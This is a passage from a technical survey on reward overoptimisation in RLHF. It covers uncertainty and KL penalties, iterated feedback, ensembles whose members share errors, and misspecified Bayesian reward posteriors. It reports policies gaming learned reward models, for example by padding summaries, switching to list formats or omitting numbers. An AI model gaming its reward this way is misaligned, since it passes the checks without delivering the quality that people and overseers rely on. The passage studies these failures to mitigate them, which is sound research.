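An uncertainty penalty does depend on the feedback. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) calculates one from a single reward model. Apart from constants, it uses the earlier formula for s(x), where x is now the response's embedding, the list of numbers the model computes just before its score. Each labelled response therefore lowers the uncertainty of similar ones. The objective also keeps the KL penalty as a separate term with its own coefficient. The paper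 assumes that the embeddings are reliable, and the theorem behind its formula assumes an infinitely wide network.

Hahami and colleagues set the variance coefficient to 1/(2β), so relaxing the KL penalty also increases the penalty for disagreement. Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.05 lets the policy move further from the reference model, but it also raises the variance coefficient from 5 to 10, doubling the penalty for the same amount of disagreement.

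Two other designs let the data loosen training directly. Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, multiply each response's contribution to the KL constraint by the variance σ² of its scores across an ensemble:

E[ σ²(x, y) · log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) ] ≤ ε

If every response's variance halves, the policy can move twice as far in KL with ε unchanged. In a simulation where variances differed widely between responses, weighting by variance lowered the standard deviation of the policy's return from 0.13 to 0.04 without changing the mean. The simulation used the correct variances, but a real ensemble's estimates of them may be wrong.

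*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) instead scales how strongly each response influences training. The weight is signal variance/(signal variance + noise variance), where the noise term grows with the width of the reward model's prediction interval. The weight is 0.5 when the two variances are equal and 0.8 when the noise variance falls to a quarter of the signal variance. Training barely encourages or discourages a very uncertain response, whereas a penalty would push the policy away from it.

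### Overoptimisation and the first ensemble results

Overoptimisation occurs when the policy's score from the reward model keeps rising while the true quality of its responses falls. To measure it, researchers often replace the human judges with a much larger reward model, the gold model. They train smaller reward models on its choices and treat its scores as the true reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced this design in 2023, and Coste and colleagues used it the same year to test ensembles of reward models.

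Coste and colleagues used a policy with 1.4 billion parameters, a gold model with 7 billion and, in the main experiments, five reward models with 44 million each. In some runs, they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. They tested two ways of optimising the reward. One was best-of-n sampling, in which they generated up to 12,500 responses and kept the highest-scoring one. The other was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

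With best-of-n sampling, neither taking the minimum of the ensemble's scores nor penalising their variance led to overoptimisation, but taking the mean did when labels were noisy. All three rules improved on a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.01 prevented it without noticeably lowering performance. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times larger (β = 0.2), which lowered performance considerably. Coste and colleagues collected feedback only once per experiment, so they did not test how either penalty should change as more feedback arrives.

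### How the policy's own drift creates uncertainty

Training a policy changes its responses. The reward model learned from the starting policy's responses, so it can become more uncertain about the policy's current responses even though its uncertainty about any given response stays the same.

The earlier two-feature example of local relaxation shows the effect. Suppose the starting policy produces responses of type (1, 0) and people rate 100 of them. Training then moves the policy to an equal mixture of the two features. The table gives the posterior standard deviation of the reward for each type of response.

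| Ratings collected | Original type | Mixed type | Type (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of the original type | 0.10 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 200 of the original type | 0.07 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 100 of the original type, 100 of the mixed type | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.17 |

As the policy moves from the original type to the mixed type, its CVaR penalty at q = 0.05 rises from 0.21 to 1.46. Another 100 ratings of the original type would barely change the penalty, but 100 ratings of the mixed type bring it back to about 0.20. They also reduce uncertainty about type (0, 1), where the policy may move next.

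Drift can cause errors even when feedback on the old responses is unlimited. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proves this for reward models that cannot represent human preferences exactly. With unlimited comparisons, such a model converges to the best approximation for the starting policy's responses. Once the policy has drifted, a different approximation would usually be better, and the gap between the two does not shrink as the old dataset grows.

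For example, let x be a response's length relative to the ideal, and let its true quality be 2x − x², which peaks at x = 1. The starting policy's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the reward model can only fit a straight line. With unlimited ratings, the fitted line is x + 1/6, so predicted reward always rises with length. At x = 2 the predicted reward is 2.17, but the true quality is 0. The line's posterior is very narrow, so an uncertainty penalty calculated from it would not stop the policy from making responses too long. A line fitted to ratings of responses between 1 and 2 would have slope −1, and training on it would make responses shorter again.

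### The iterated RLHF experiment

Iterated RLHF addresses drift by collecting new comparisons on the current policy's responses, retraining the reward model and optimising the policy again. Several large developers use it. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) examines whether iterating removes overoptimisation or only postpones it.

They ran four rounds with a policy of 410 million parameters. In each round:

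1. The latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions.
2. A 7-billion-parameter reward model, standing in for human judges, chose the better response.
3. A new reward model with 70 million parameters, or 160 million in some runs, learned from the comparisons.
4. PPO optimised the policy for 6,000 steps.

Wolf and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.0001 in every round, ran most configurations with eight random seeds, and scored the policies on 2,000 unseen instructions. They varied three parts of the procedure.

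| Part of the procedure | Options | Result with the smaller reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback for the reward model | Newest round only; a fixed-size sample from all rounds; all rounds pooled | Pooling was best |
| Reward for the policy | Newest model; mean or minimum of all models' scores; one model with averaged weights | Combining models did not match pooling the feedback |
| Starting policy for each round | Original; previous round's policy; a blend of earlier policies | The original was most robust |

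Overoptimisation fell over the rounds. In the first round, the gold score collapsed and became negative once the policy had moved about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model still had positive gold scores at that distance, whichever feedback option they used. The gap between the learned reward and the gold score also narrowed, but the gains levelled off after about three rounds and some overoptimisation remained.

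Wolf and colleagues also put the learned and gold rewards on the same scale and compared their full distributions, which revealed part of the problem that the average scores did not show. In every round, the two distributions moved apart again once the policy was far from the responses in the training data, and they did so fastest in the first round. Each new reward model was therefore accurate over a wider range of responses, but the policy could still move outside that range.

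#### Why pooling worked

Pooling gave the fourth reward model four rounds of comparisons instead of one. A single round's worth of comparisons sampled from all rounds did only slightly better than the newest data alone, so the amount of feedback seems to have mattered more than the mixture. Old data also helps the reward model retain what it learned earlier, though this benefit is smaller. In *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025), a reward model updated only on comparisons between new and previous policies became slightly worse.

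With the 160-million-parameter reward models, taking the mean or the minimum of all rounds' models performed nearly as well as pooling by the fourth round. The minimum becomes stricter over time because each round adds another model that can lower a response's score. If the models' scores were independent draws from a Gaussian distribution, the lowest would lie on average 0.56 standard deviations below the mean with two models and 1.03 below with four. The minimum performed well even though this is the opposite of relaxing conservatism. The total penalty can fall only if the models agree more over time, and the early models are never updated with later feedback.

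#### What the experiment says about relaxing caution

When every round starts from the same policy with the same KL coefficient, only the reward model changes. The improvement must therefore come from better reward models rather than from a relaxed KL penalty.

However, the penalty was very weak. At a distance of 200 nats, a coefficient of 0.0001 subtracts only 0.02 from the reward, compared with 2 for the small coefficient that worked in the ensemble experiments of Coste and colleagues. The penalty barely constrained the policies, which probably explains why they overoptimised so badly in the first round. The experiment shows that more feedback makes weak regularisation less harmful, but not how quickly to relax a stronger penalty.

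It does show the danger of relaxing too early. Some runs continued from the previous round's policy and measured the KL penalty from that policy, so the limit on total drift loosened each round. These policies overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Runs that sampled feedback the same way but restarted from the original policy improved every round.

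Better reward models were therefore not enough to repair the damaged policies. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of entropy, which means the policy's responses had become too uniform. Reinforcement learning improves a policy by comparing its different responses, so the policy learns little when they are nearly all alike. Blending policies helped on average but did not fix the worst runs. Restarting avoids the problem but discards earlier progress.

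More rounds of feedback would not necessarily make the reward model converge. The process is stable if a policy optimised against the reward model produces responses that, once labelled, lead to the same reward model again. An existing theorem guarantees convergence to such a point if, among other conditions, small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the policy's responses. Wolf and colleagues point out that PPO does not generally meet this condition, because a slightly different reward can lead to a very different policy. The results come from small models and one simulated judge whose preferences never changed.

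### Changing the KL penalty between rounds

Holding the penalty coefficient β constant is an ordinary choice in iterated training. *DRIFT* (2025), for example, keeps it at 0.1 across rounds of direct preference optimisation (DPO) and changes only the data and the starting model. Researchers have tested relaxing the penalty by lowering β or by updating the reference model to the current policy.

In theory, resetting the reference model after each round can be equivalent to lowering the KL coefficient β. The first round multiplies each response's probability under the original model by exp(r/β), up to normalisation, where r is the response's reward. If the resulting model becomes the new reference, the second round multiplies by exp(r/β) again, so after k rounds the total factor is exp(kr/β). A single round with the original reference and coefficient β/k would produce the same factor. This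 assumes that the reward model stays the same and that training fully converges in every round.

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) found that lowering the coefficient to β/i in round i worked notably better for summarising Reddit posts than keeping it fixed, but not as well as moving the reference. They suggest that a moving reference keeps the policy near the good region found in the previous round, while a smaller β lets it move further in any direction.

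The next table shows how often judges preferred the trained model's response over a reference response. A gold reward model judged the summaries, and GPT-4.1 Nano judged the answers to general instructions. The researchers tuned β separately for each method.

| Task and model | Fixed reference | Moving reference |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
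| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |
| Instructions, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.9% | 17.4% |
| Instructions, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 27.6% | 27.1% |
| Instructions, Qwen 2.5 3B | 52.8% | 49.2% |

Moving the reference helped a lot in three of the four summary experiments but hardly at all on instructions. The quality of the reward model may explain part of the difference. Ackermann and colleagues repeated the 1.5B instruction experiment with three separately trained starting policies and reward models. With the most accurate reward model, moving the reference raised the win rate from 38.5% to 42.4%. With the other two, it lowered the win rate from 25.1% to 22.3% and from 27.6% to 27.1%. Three runs are too few to establish a pattern, but these results are consistent with the idea that relaxation helps only when the reward model is good enough.

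No new feedback arrived during any of these runs, so both methods are time-driven schedules. The gains show that the fixed penalty was stricter than the existing reward model required. An earlier experiment by Ackermann and colleagues (2025) supports this. They moved the reference while keeping the original reward model, and the win rate on summaries rose from 59.6% to 67.5%. Their full method also retrained the reward model, giving more weight to old comparisons that the current policy might produce, and reached 71.7%. These figures come from a single seed, and the reweighting was slight. At their settings, a pair that had become e⁵⁰ times less likely kept about 95% of its weight.

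Wolf and colleagues' continued policies also had a moving reference, but did much worse. Their reward models learned from 1,000 instructions per round, compared with about 278,000 comparisons in the 2026 summary experiments, and their KL penalty hardly restrained the first round. The policy that became the new reference had therefore already overoptimised. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) describes the same problem in iterated DPO, where a policy distorted by noisy preferences becomes the next reference and passes on its errors. A schedule that sets the coefficient to β/i would not adjust for such a failure, because it depends only on the round number.

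Keeping each policy update small does not prevent overoptimisation, because many small updates can still take the policy far from anything people have judged. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports that PPO kept the change between successive policies small even in runs that eventually overoptimised after the KL coefficient was relaxed.

### Adapting the uncertainty penalty

Most work on uncertainty penalties updates the uncertainty estimate but keeps its coefficient fixed. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) subtracts a fixed multiple of the estimate from the reward. It recalculates the estimate throughout training by comparing each response's reward distribution with those of the policy's most recent responses. The penalty can therefore change without new human feedback, so a smaller penalty does not necessarily mean that feedback has resolved the uncertainty.

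A schedule that lowered either coefficient as human labels arrived would need a test of whether the reward model still works on the policy's responses. One candidate is the outlier test in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025), which compares the reward model's internal representation of each response with its representations of the starting model's responses. A response counts as an outlier if the starting model would rarely produce a difference that large, for example less than 1% of the time. Responses that exploited the reward model were consistently outliers.

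Developers can use the share of outliers to choose a penalty coefficient or to end a run early, before the policy reaches a state that later rounds cannot repair. In iterated training, they would also have to update the baseline. Otherwise, a policy that has learned a new kind of response would still be flagged even after people had judged those responses good.

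## Why an ensemble can agree and still be wrong

Disagreement between ensemble members reveals errors that differ between them, but not errors that they all make. More feedback can therefore bring the members into agreement without correcting the errors they share. A rule that lowers the uncertainty penalty as members come to agree can then lower it while those errors remain.

### Reward models with different pretraining

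*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) provided the first clear evidence of shared errors in reward ensembles. The researchers pretrained five copies of the T5 language model at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The copies differed only in the random seed, which set their starting weights and the sample of text they learned from. They then fine-tuned each copy five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each size and task. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, replying as a helpful assistant, and summarising news articles without factual errors.

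On test data similar to the training data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. Their scores diverged on responses that one of them had selected. The table shows how other models scored the summary that a 3-billion-parameter model rated highest out of 64 Reddit summaries.

| Model giving the score | Average summary | Best of 64 | Gain |
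|---|---|---|---|
| The model that chose | 0.67 | 2.88 | 2.21 |
| Same pretraining, different fine-tuning seed | 0.67 | 2.63 | 1.96 |
| Different pretraining | 0.67 | 2.35 | 1.68 |

The first model overstated its gain by 0.53 when compared with models that had different pretraining, but by only 0.25 when compared with models that had the same pretraining. The models with the same pretraining therefore shared about half of the error. The true overstatement may be larger than 0.53, because even the models with different pretraining had the same architecture and preference data.

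Averaging the scores of five reward models worked better than using a single model. A larger reward model compared the summary each method selected from 64 candidates with the starting policy's output. It scored the selected summary higher 85.3% of the time for a single model, 87.3% for an ensemble that varied only the fine-tuning seed, and 90.0% for one that varied the pretraining seed. Penalising disagreement did not improve on the mean in the ensemble with different pretraining seeds, where subtracting the standard deviation gave 89.5% and taking the minimum gave 88.3%. These cautious rules were slightly ahead of the mean only for the smallest models.

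Reinforcement learning then exposed flaws that even the ensembles with different pretraining did not prevent:

- The assistant wrote about half of its answers as lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the preference data.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied much more of the original post.
- News summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong.

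People's preferences only partly explain this. The labels slightly favoured longer summaries and more copying, and training greatly exaggerated both, but people had shown no detectable preference for lists. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models trained on the same data disagree mainly about borderline cases. Far from the training data, where reinforcement learning moves the policy, they can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

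Disagreement among the reward models gave some warning. As reinforcement learning went on, they ranked the policy's summaries less similarly, especially when their pretraining differed. But disagreement could not reveal a trait that every model rewarded.

These results are less favourable to ensembles than those of Coste and colleagues, whose ensembles prevented overoptimisation in best-of-n sampling. One likely reason is that they used the same gold model to label the training data and evaluate the results. The labels could contain random errors but no systematic bias, which removed one source of shared error.

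### Shared and individual error

Afrin and Shihab give a simple model of why disagreement misses some errors. For a given prompt, they write ensemble member j's score for a response as:

score_j = q + b_j + c + u_j

- q is the response's true quality.
- b_j is the member's offset, which is the same for every response to the prompt.
- c is the shared error, which varies between responses but is the same for every member.
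- u_j is the member's individual error.

Suppose that c and the individual errors are independent with mean zero, and that all J members have individual errors of equal variance. Leaving the offsets aside, the error of the mean score is c plus the average of the u_j, so:

variance of the mean's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

Disagreement is the average squared distance between the members' scores and their mean. Since q and c appear in every score, they cancel when the mean is subtracted:

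expected disagreement = ((J − 1)/J) · Var(u)

Averaging therefore does not change the shared error, and disagreement depends only on the individual errors. Suppose an ensemble has four members, and more labels cut the variance of their individual errors to a quarter of what it was without changing the shared error.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of shared error | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Variance of individual error | 0.50 | 0.125 |
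| Expected disagreement | 0.375 | 0.094 |
| Variance of the mean's error | 0.625 | 0.531 |

A variance penalty would fall by 75%, even though the variance of the error it is meant to cover has fallen by only 15%. Labels can also reduce shared error if they cover the responses that all members misjudge and people judge those responses correctly, but not if the labels have a consistent bias.

Ensembles are especially prone to shared error when their members have a lot in common. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes an ensemble of ten scoring layers on top of one language model with 2 billion parameters. It needs about 9 gigabytes of storage, compared with about 90 for ten separate models, but each member has only about 2,000 trainable weights of its own. The paper concludes that disagreement among the ten reflects real differences in what they learned, but if the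 language model represents a good and a bad response in the same way, all ten layers will give them equal scores.

Conversely, ensemble members can disagree about every response to a prompt, even if they rank the responses identically, because each member's scores for that prompt can have a different constant offset. Pairwise comparisons don't determine these offsets, so Eisenstein and colleagues added a small training term that pushes the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero. Without this term, a minimum or median across members would be meaningless.

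#### Why the scores cannot reveal the shared error

Suppose every member gives list-formatted answers an extra point. Lists may be one point better, or every member may overrate them. The scores are the same in both cases, so any statistic calculated from them is also the same.

Afrin and Shihab's general proof works the same way. They replace the true quality q with q + h and the shared error c with c − h, where h is any function of the response that averages zero. The two changes cancel in every score, so adding members or combining their scores more cleverly cannot distinguish the original q and c from the altered ones. That requires evidence from outside the ensemble or an assumption about the form of shared errors.

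### The effective number of members

Correlation between errors also limits how much averaging can help. Let each member's error have variance σ², and let the average correlation between two members' errors be ρ. The variance of the sum of J errors has J terms equal to σ² and J(J − 1) terms that average ρσ². Dividing by J² gives the variance of the mean:

σ² · (1 + (J − 1)ρ) / J

The mean of n independent errors would have variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent members that would do as well:

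J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

In the example, half of each member's error variance is shared at first, so ρ = 0.5 and the four members are equivalent to J_eff = 4/2.5 = 1.6 independent ones. After the extra labels, ρ is 0.8 and J_eff falls to 1.18. Each member has become more accurate, but most of its remaining error is shared. Adding members helps little, because J_eff cannot exceed 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.5, even 100 members are equivalent to only 1.98 independent ones.

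Afrin and Shihab measured this with reward models from three families (DeBERTa, Gemma and Mistral). A panel of four was equivalent to 1.56 independent members on responses from one small language model and 1.49 on responses from another. Going from one member to four lowered the variance of the error by just under 40% in both cases, whereas four equally accurate, independent members would have lowered it by 75%. They treated the scores of a separate Llama-based reward model as the true quality, so the figures depend on that model's accuracy.

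Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a similar result for language models that act as judges. The panel had nine models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and was given four tests. Three tests asked how sentences relate, for example whether one follows from another, and had answers from 100 people for each item. The fourth, RewardBench, asked which of two responses is better. The last column estimates how accurate a majority vote would be if the same judges made independent errors.

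| Test | Effective judges | Majority vote | Best single judge | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, so no number of similar judges could be worth more than about 2.6 independent ones. Choosing judges from different developers hardly helped. Errors had a correlation of about 0.44 within a model family and 0.39 across families, and the three most correlated pairs were all from different developers. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

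Kohli also found that all nine judges gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI items, and that 9.1% of those answers were wrong. If the judges had erred independently, about 0.02% would have been wrong. When at least one judge disagreed, the majority answer was wrong 36.9% of the time. Disagreement was therefore a useful warning, but unanimity did not prove that an answer was right.

Some of the correlation comes from ambiguous questions, where the majority answer is not clearly right. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges. The study did not train a policy against the panel, and doing so could have made the shared errors more harmful.

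### Searching through more candidates

A shared error does more damage when a system searches for high scores, because the search favours responses that the ensemble overrates. Suppose the system generates K responses and keeps the one with the highest mean score. Afrin and Shihab bound how far that score is expected to exceed the response's true quality, apart from the average offset:

expected overstatement ≤ √(2v · ln K)

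Here v is the variance of the mean's error, provided that large errors are no more common than in a Gaussian distribution. Then, for any positive number t, the expected largest of K errors is at most (ln K)/t + tv/2. Minimizing this bound over t gives the formula. The expected loss in true quality, compared with the best of the K responses, is at most twice the formula's value.

The bound grows slowly, since squaring the number of candidates multiplies the bound by only √2. The growth still matters if the system searches more candidates when the ensemble members disagree less. The table continues the four-member example.

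| | 32 candidates | 1,024 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Before the extra labels (v = 0.625) | 2.08 | 2.94 |
| After the extra labels (v = 0.531) | 1.92 | 2.71 |

If the 75% fall in disagreement leads the system to search 1,024 candidates instead of 32, the bound rises from 2.08 to 2.71, even though the ensemble has improved. Keeping the bound at 2.08 would limit the system to 59 candidates.

These are upper limits, and typical errors may be much smaller. Across 120 simulated settings with Gaussian errors, the average overstatement never exceeded 56% of its bound, and the average loss in quality never exceeded 12% of its bound. The result also covers a search that adapts to earlier scores, but only if the errors still meet the same assumptions after each step. Reinforcement learning can break this condition by moving the policy towards responses that the ensemble scores less accurately.

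### Measuring shared error with outside evidence

Measuring shared error requires a separate signal of quality, such as human ratings or a checker with access to the right answer. If that signal is noisy, its noise looks like shared error because it shifts every member's measured error by the same amount. In a simulation by Afrin and Shihab, the true variance of the mean's error was 0.625, but measuring it against a signal with a noise variance of 1 gave an estimate of 1.63.

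A second signal can fix this. The method measures the ensemble's error against each signal separately, then takes the covariance of the two results. The signals' mistakes cancel on average if they are independent of each other and of the ensemble's errors. In the simulation, the method gave 0.623.

Afrin and Shihab turned this method into a certificate, a guaranteed upper limit on the error of the response that a search selects. They tested it on school maths problems, using a check of the final answer as one signal and a reward model as the other. For each of 80 problems, they compared two candidate answers, which removes any offset specific to the problem. The certificate adds a margin to the estimated variance to allow for the small sample. With m pairs, their score ranges and a 2.5% chance of error, the margin is:

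4 · √( ln(1/0.025) / (2m) )

With m = 80 pairs, the margin is 0.61, while the median variance estimate was 0.017. The guaranteed limit was therefore no better than the largest error the scoring scale allows in all 855 combinations of panel, scoring rule and number of candidates. The margin shrinks as 1/√m, so reducing it to 0.017 would take about 100,000 pairs.

Finding two suitable signals may be even harder than collecting the data. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families as possible signals. The models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Because the second correlation is negative, at least one model must be a poor measure of quality on open-ended prompts, and it is hard to know which without a checkable answer.

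### Why good calibration is not enough

Developers can test a reward model's uncertainty on labelled comparisons. The model is calibrated if, for example, people prefer a response about 70% of the time when the model gives it a 70% chance of being preferred. A model can be well calibrated on average without showing which of its predictions are wrong. Gleave and Irving found that their ensemble's combined predictions were well calibrated, but disagreement among its members was a poor guide to its errors.

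*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty, including two kinds of ensemble. Each method gives a range for the probability that people prefer one response to another. The average calibration error of these ranges on RewardBench was very low, below 0.01, but this measure penalises only ranges that are too narrow. A method that always gave a range of 0% to 100% would get a perfect score. The paper therefore adds a second score that rewards confident, correct predictions. No method was consistently best on this score, and the size and prior training of the underlying model mattered most. Gains levelled off as models grew, which the paper attributes to overconfidence in larger models.

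The comparison did not include training a policy against the reward models. Before relaxing a penalty, a designer needs to know the reward models' error on the responses that training would select, which a fixed benchmark does not measure.

### How much ensembles still help

Ensembles are still useful because a single network can make large errors, and averaging reduces them. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023), an agent earned reward for staying in one of two connected rooms. The feedback contained little information about the other room, so a single reward network sometimes gave very high scores there by accident. Many new agents trained on the finished reward function did much worse than the original agent, and some earned almost nothing. When the reward was the average of five networks, all the new agents did at least as well as the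 original. Averaging shrank the accidental high scores because they differed between networks.

The gains are smaller in language model experiments. In Eisenstein and colleagues' Reddit task, an ensemble of five reward models with different pretraining raised the win rate by 4.7 percentage points over a single model, and varying only the fine-tuning seed raised it by 2.0 points. In their assistant task, the gains were 3.7 and 2.6 points.

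In their most careful comparison, Afrin and Shihab tested every possible panel of five reward models on the same maths problems. The full panel selected a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than the average single model (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 5.8 points). It also overstated the selected answer's score by 0.107 less. The policy solved only about 3% of problems per attempt, so the gain may differ for stronger policies.

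None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores, including taking the minimum and penalizing disagreement, selected significantly more correct answers than the plain mean. With 32 candidates per problem, the candidate with the highest mean score across all five models was correct for 10% of the test problems. For another 27%, at least one candidate was correct but a wrong one scored higher.

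## When the posterior narrows around the wrong reward

A Bayesian learner can fail much as an ensemble does when its members share an error. If the learner is misspecified, meaning that every hypothesis it considers is false, its reward posterior can still narrow and its caution relax. The hypotheses may be wrong about the reward, for example because they leave out something people care about, or wrong about how people give feedback.

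### Where the posterior goes

Bayes' rule compares hypotheses only with one another. Suppose labels come from a true distribution P₀, while hypotheses A and B predict the distributions P_A and P_B. Each label y multiplies the odds of A over B by P_A(y)/P_B(y). The logarithm of that factor averages:

KL(P₀ ‖ P_B) − KL(P₀ ‖ P_A)

If reward hypothesis A's predictions are closer to the truth than hypothesis B's by a margin d, the odds of A over B grow roughly as exp(n·d) over n labels. This happens whether A is true or just less wrong than B.

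Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, worked out the shape of the posterior in this case for models with finitely many parameters. As labels accumulate, it approaches a normal distribution around θ*, the hypothesis with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, and its width shrinks as 1/√n. Their main conditions are:

- Exactly one hypothesis is closest, and the divergence rises quadratically around it.
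- The prior density is continuous and positive near that hypothesis.
- The log-likelihood changes smoothly with the parameters.
- The data can distinguish θ* from hypotheses further away.

No condition requires θ* to be the true parameter. The CVaR penalty therefore shrinks at the same 1/√n rate as under a correct model, and the agent cannot tell from that rate that its model is wrong.

For models with infinitely many parameters, *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) requires enough prior probability near the closest hypothesis and a limit on the model's complexity. It also shows that a learner that wrongly assumes normally distributed noise can still recover the correct regression function if its prior covers that function. A wrong assumption does harm when it moves θ* away from the quantity the agent needs to know.

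### The running example with biased labels

In the earlier example, an agent chose between a safe action worth 1.0 and an uncertain action with a posterior mean of 1.5. If every label is 0.8 too high, the uncertain action is really worth 0.7, but the labels still average 1.5, so the agent's calculations don't change. It switches to the uncertain action after 17 labels at q = 0.05, and then each time it acts, it gets 0.3 less than the safe action would have given.

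| Labels | Cautious value | Posterior probability that the uncertain action is worse | Posterior standard deviations between the mean and the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.56 | 31% | 0.8 |
| 17 | 1.01 | 1.7% | 3.4 |
| 99 | 1.29 | 1 in 3.5 million | 8.0 |

The correct answer to the question in the third column is 100% in every row, but more labels make the agent more certain of the opposite. The cautious value exceeds the true value of 0.7 from the sixth label onwards, so it stops being a lower bound well before the switch.

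A stricter risk level only delays the mistake. The agent switches after 28 labels at q = 0.01 and after 45 at q = 0.001. For any fixed q above zero, the penalty c(q)·s tends to zero as labels accumulate, while the bias stays at 0.8.

The labels don't reveal the problem because they follow a normal distribution with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 1, exactly as the hypothesis "this action is worth 1.5" predicts. The KL divergence at θ* is therefore zero. In the earlier example of a curved reward, ratings of random settings exposed the wrong model because no straight line could fit them. Here the model fits the labels perfectly, so only evidence without the same bias could reveal the error.

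### A posterior of the wrong width

Even when θ* is the right answer, misspecification can make the posterior too narrow. Bochkina (2022), in *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models*, reviews the reason. Let D be the curvature of the expected log-likelihood at θ*, and let V be the variance of its slope from one label to the next. With n labels:

posterior covariance ≈ D⁻¹/n

covariance of the estimate's actual error ≈ D⁻¹VD⁻¹/n

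The two agree when the model is correct, because then D = V. Under misspecification they can differ by any amount, and more labels do not reduce the difference.

Kleijn and van der Vaart give the simplest case, in which the learner assumes noise with a standard deviation of 1 but the true standard deviation is σ. If σ = 3, a 95% posterior interval contains θ* only 49% of the time. The cautious value at q = 0.05 overestimates θ* about 25% of the time, compared with 2% under the correct model. These rates hold for any large n. Entering each label nine times and treating the copies as independent has the same effect, so a dataset in which a few people supplied most of the judgements can produce a posterior that is far too narrow.

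### When the posterior does not settle on the best hypothesis

If two hypotheses are equally close to the truth, the posterior may never converge to either one. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that a misspecified posterior ends up confined to a set that can contain more than one hypothesis, and that it need not converge within that set.

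Suppose the uncertain action is worth 1.1 and the agent considers only the values 0.7 and 1.5, with unbiased labels and a noise standard deviation of 1. Both values are equally far from 1.1, so the log odds follow a random walk with steps of standard deviation 0.8. After 100 labels, there is a 71% chance that one hypothesis has a posterior probability above 95%. Chance determines which one, and therefore which action the agent chooses, because the safe action's value of 1.0 lies between 0.7 and 1.5. The posterior can therefore narrow around one hypothesis even when it is no closer to the truth than the other.

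The posterior can also favour bad hypotheses when a single best one exists. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) fitted polynomials of degree up to 50 to data whose true curve was a flat line at zero. About half the points lay exactly at (0, 0) and the rest were spread along the line with random noise, but the models assumed equal noise everywhere. The flat line was the best model available and had substantial prior probability, yet with 100 points the posterior gave more weight to complicated curves that predicted badly. In their experiments, larger samples shifted the posterior towards worse, higher-dimensional models.

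This can happen because a Bayesian learner predicts with an average over hypotheses. An average of many wavy curves that all pass close to (0, 0) is narrow there and wide elsewhere, so it fits the uneven noise better than any single curve with constant noise. The posterior then favors a set of bad hypotheses because their average predicts well. Grünwald and van Ommen do not prove that the failure persists with unlimited data. In a variant with one large but finite model, the posterior eventually recovered, though it needed far more data than a correct model would.

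Bochkina attributes the result of a related example, with 40 features and 100 observations, partly to strong prior settings and the large number of parameters relative to data. However, Grünwald and van Ommen had already varied the priors and got qualitatively the same results. On both accounts, the posterior does not automatically concentrate on the best hypothesis. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) likewise uses examples to show that concentration requires stronger assumptions than some prior probability near the best hypothesis. Human feedback may well have uneven noise, since people find some comparisons obvious and others nearly impossible, but the experiments concern regression, not preferences.

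An agent that acts while it learns also affects which data it sees. In the earlier example of response length, the closest straight line slopes up when the responses are short and down when they are long, so the policy helps determine what the reward model learns. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, study such agents in economics and note that their actions do not always converge.

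### A wrong model of how people choose

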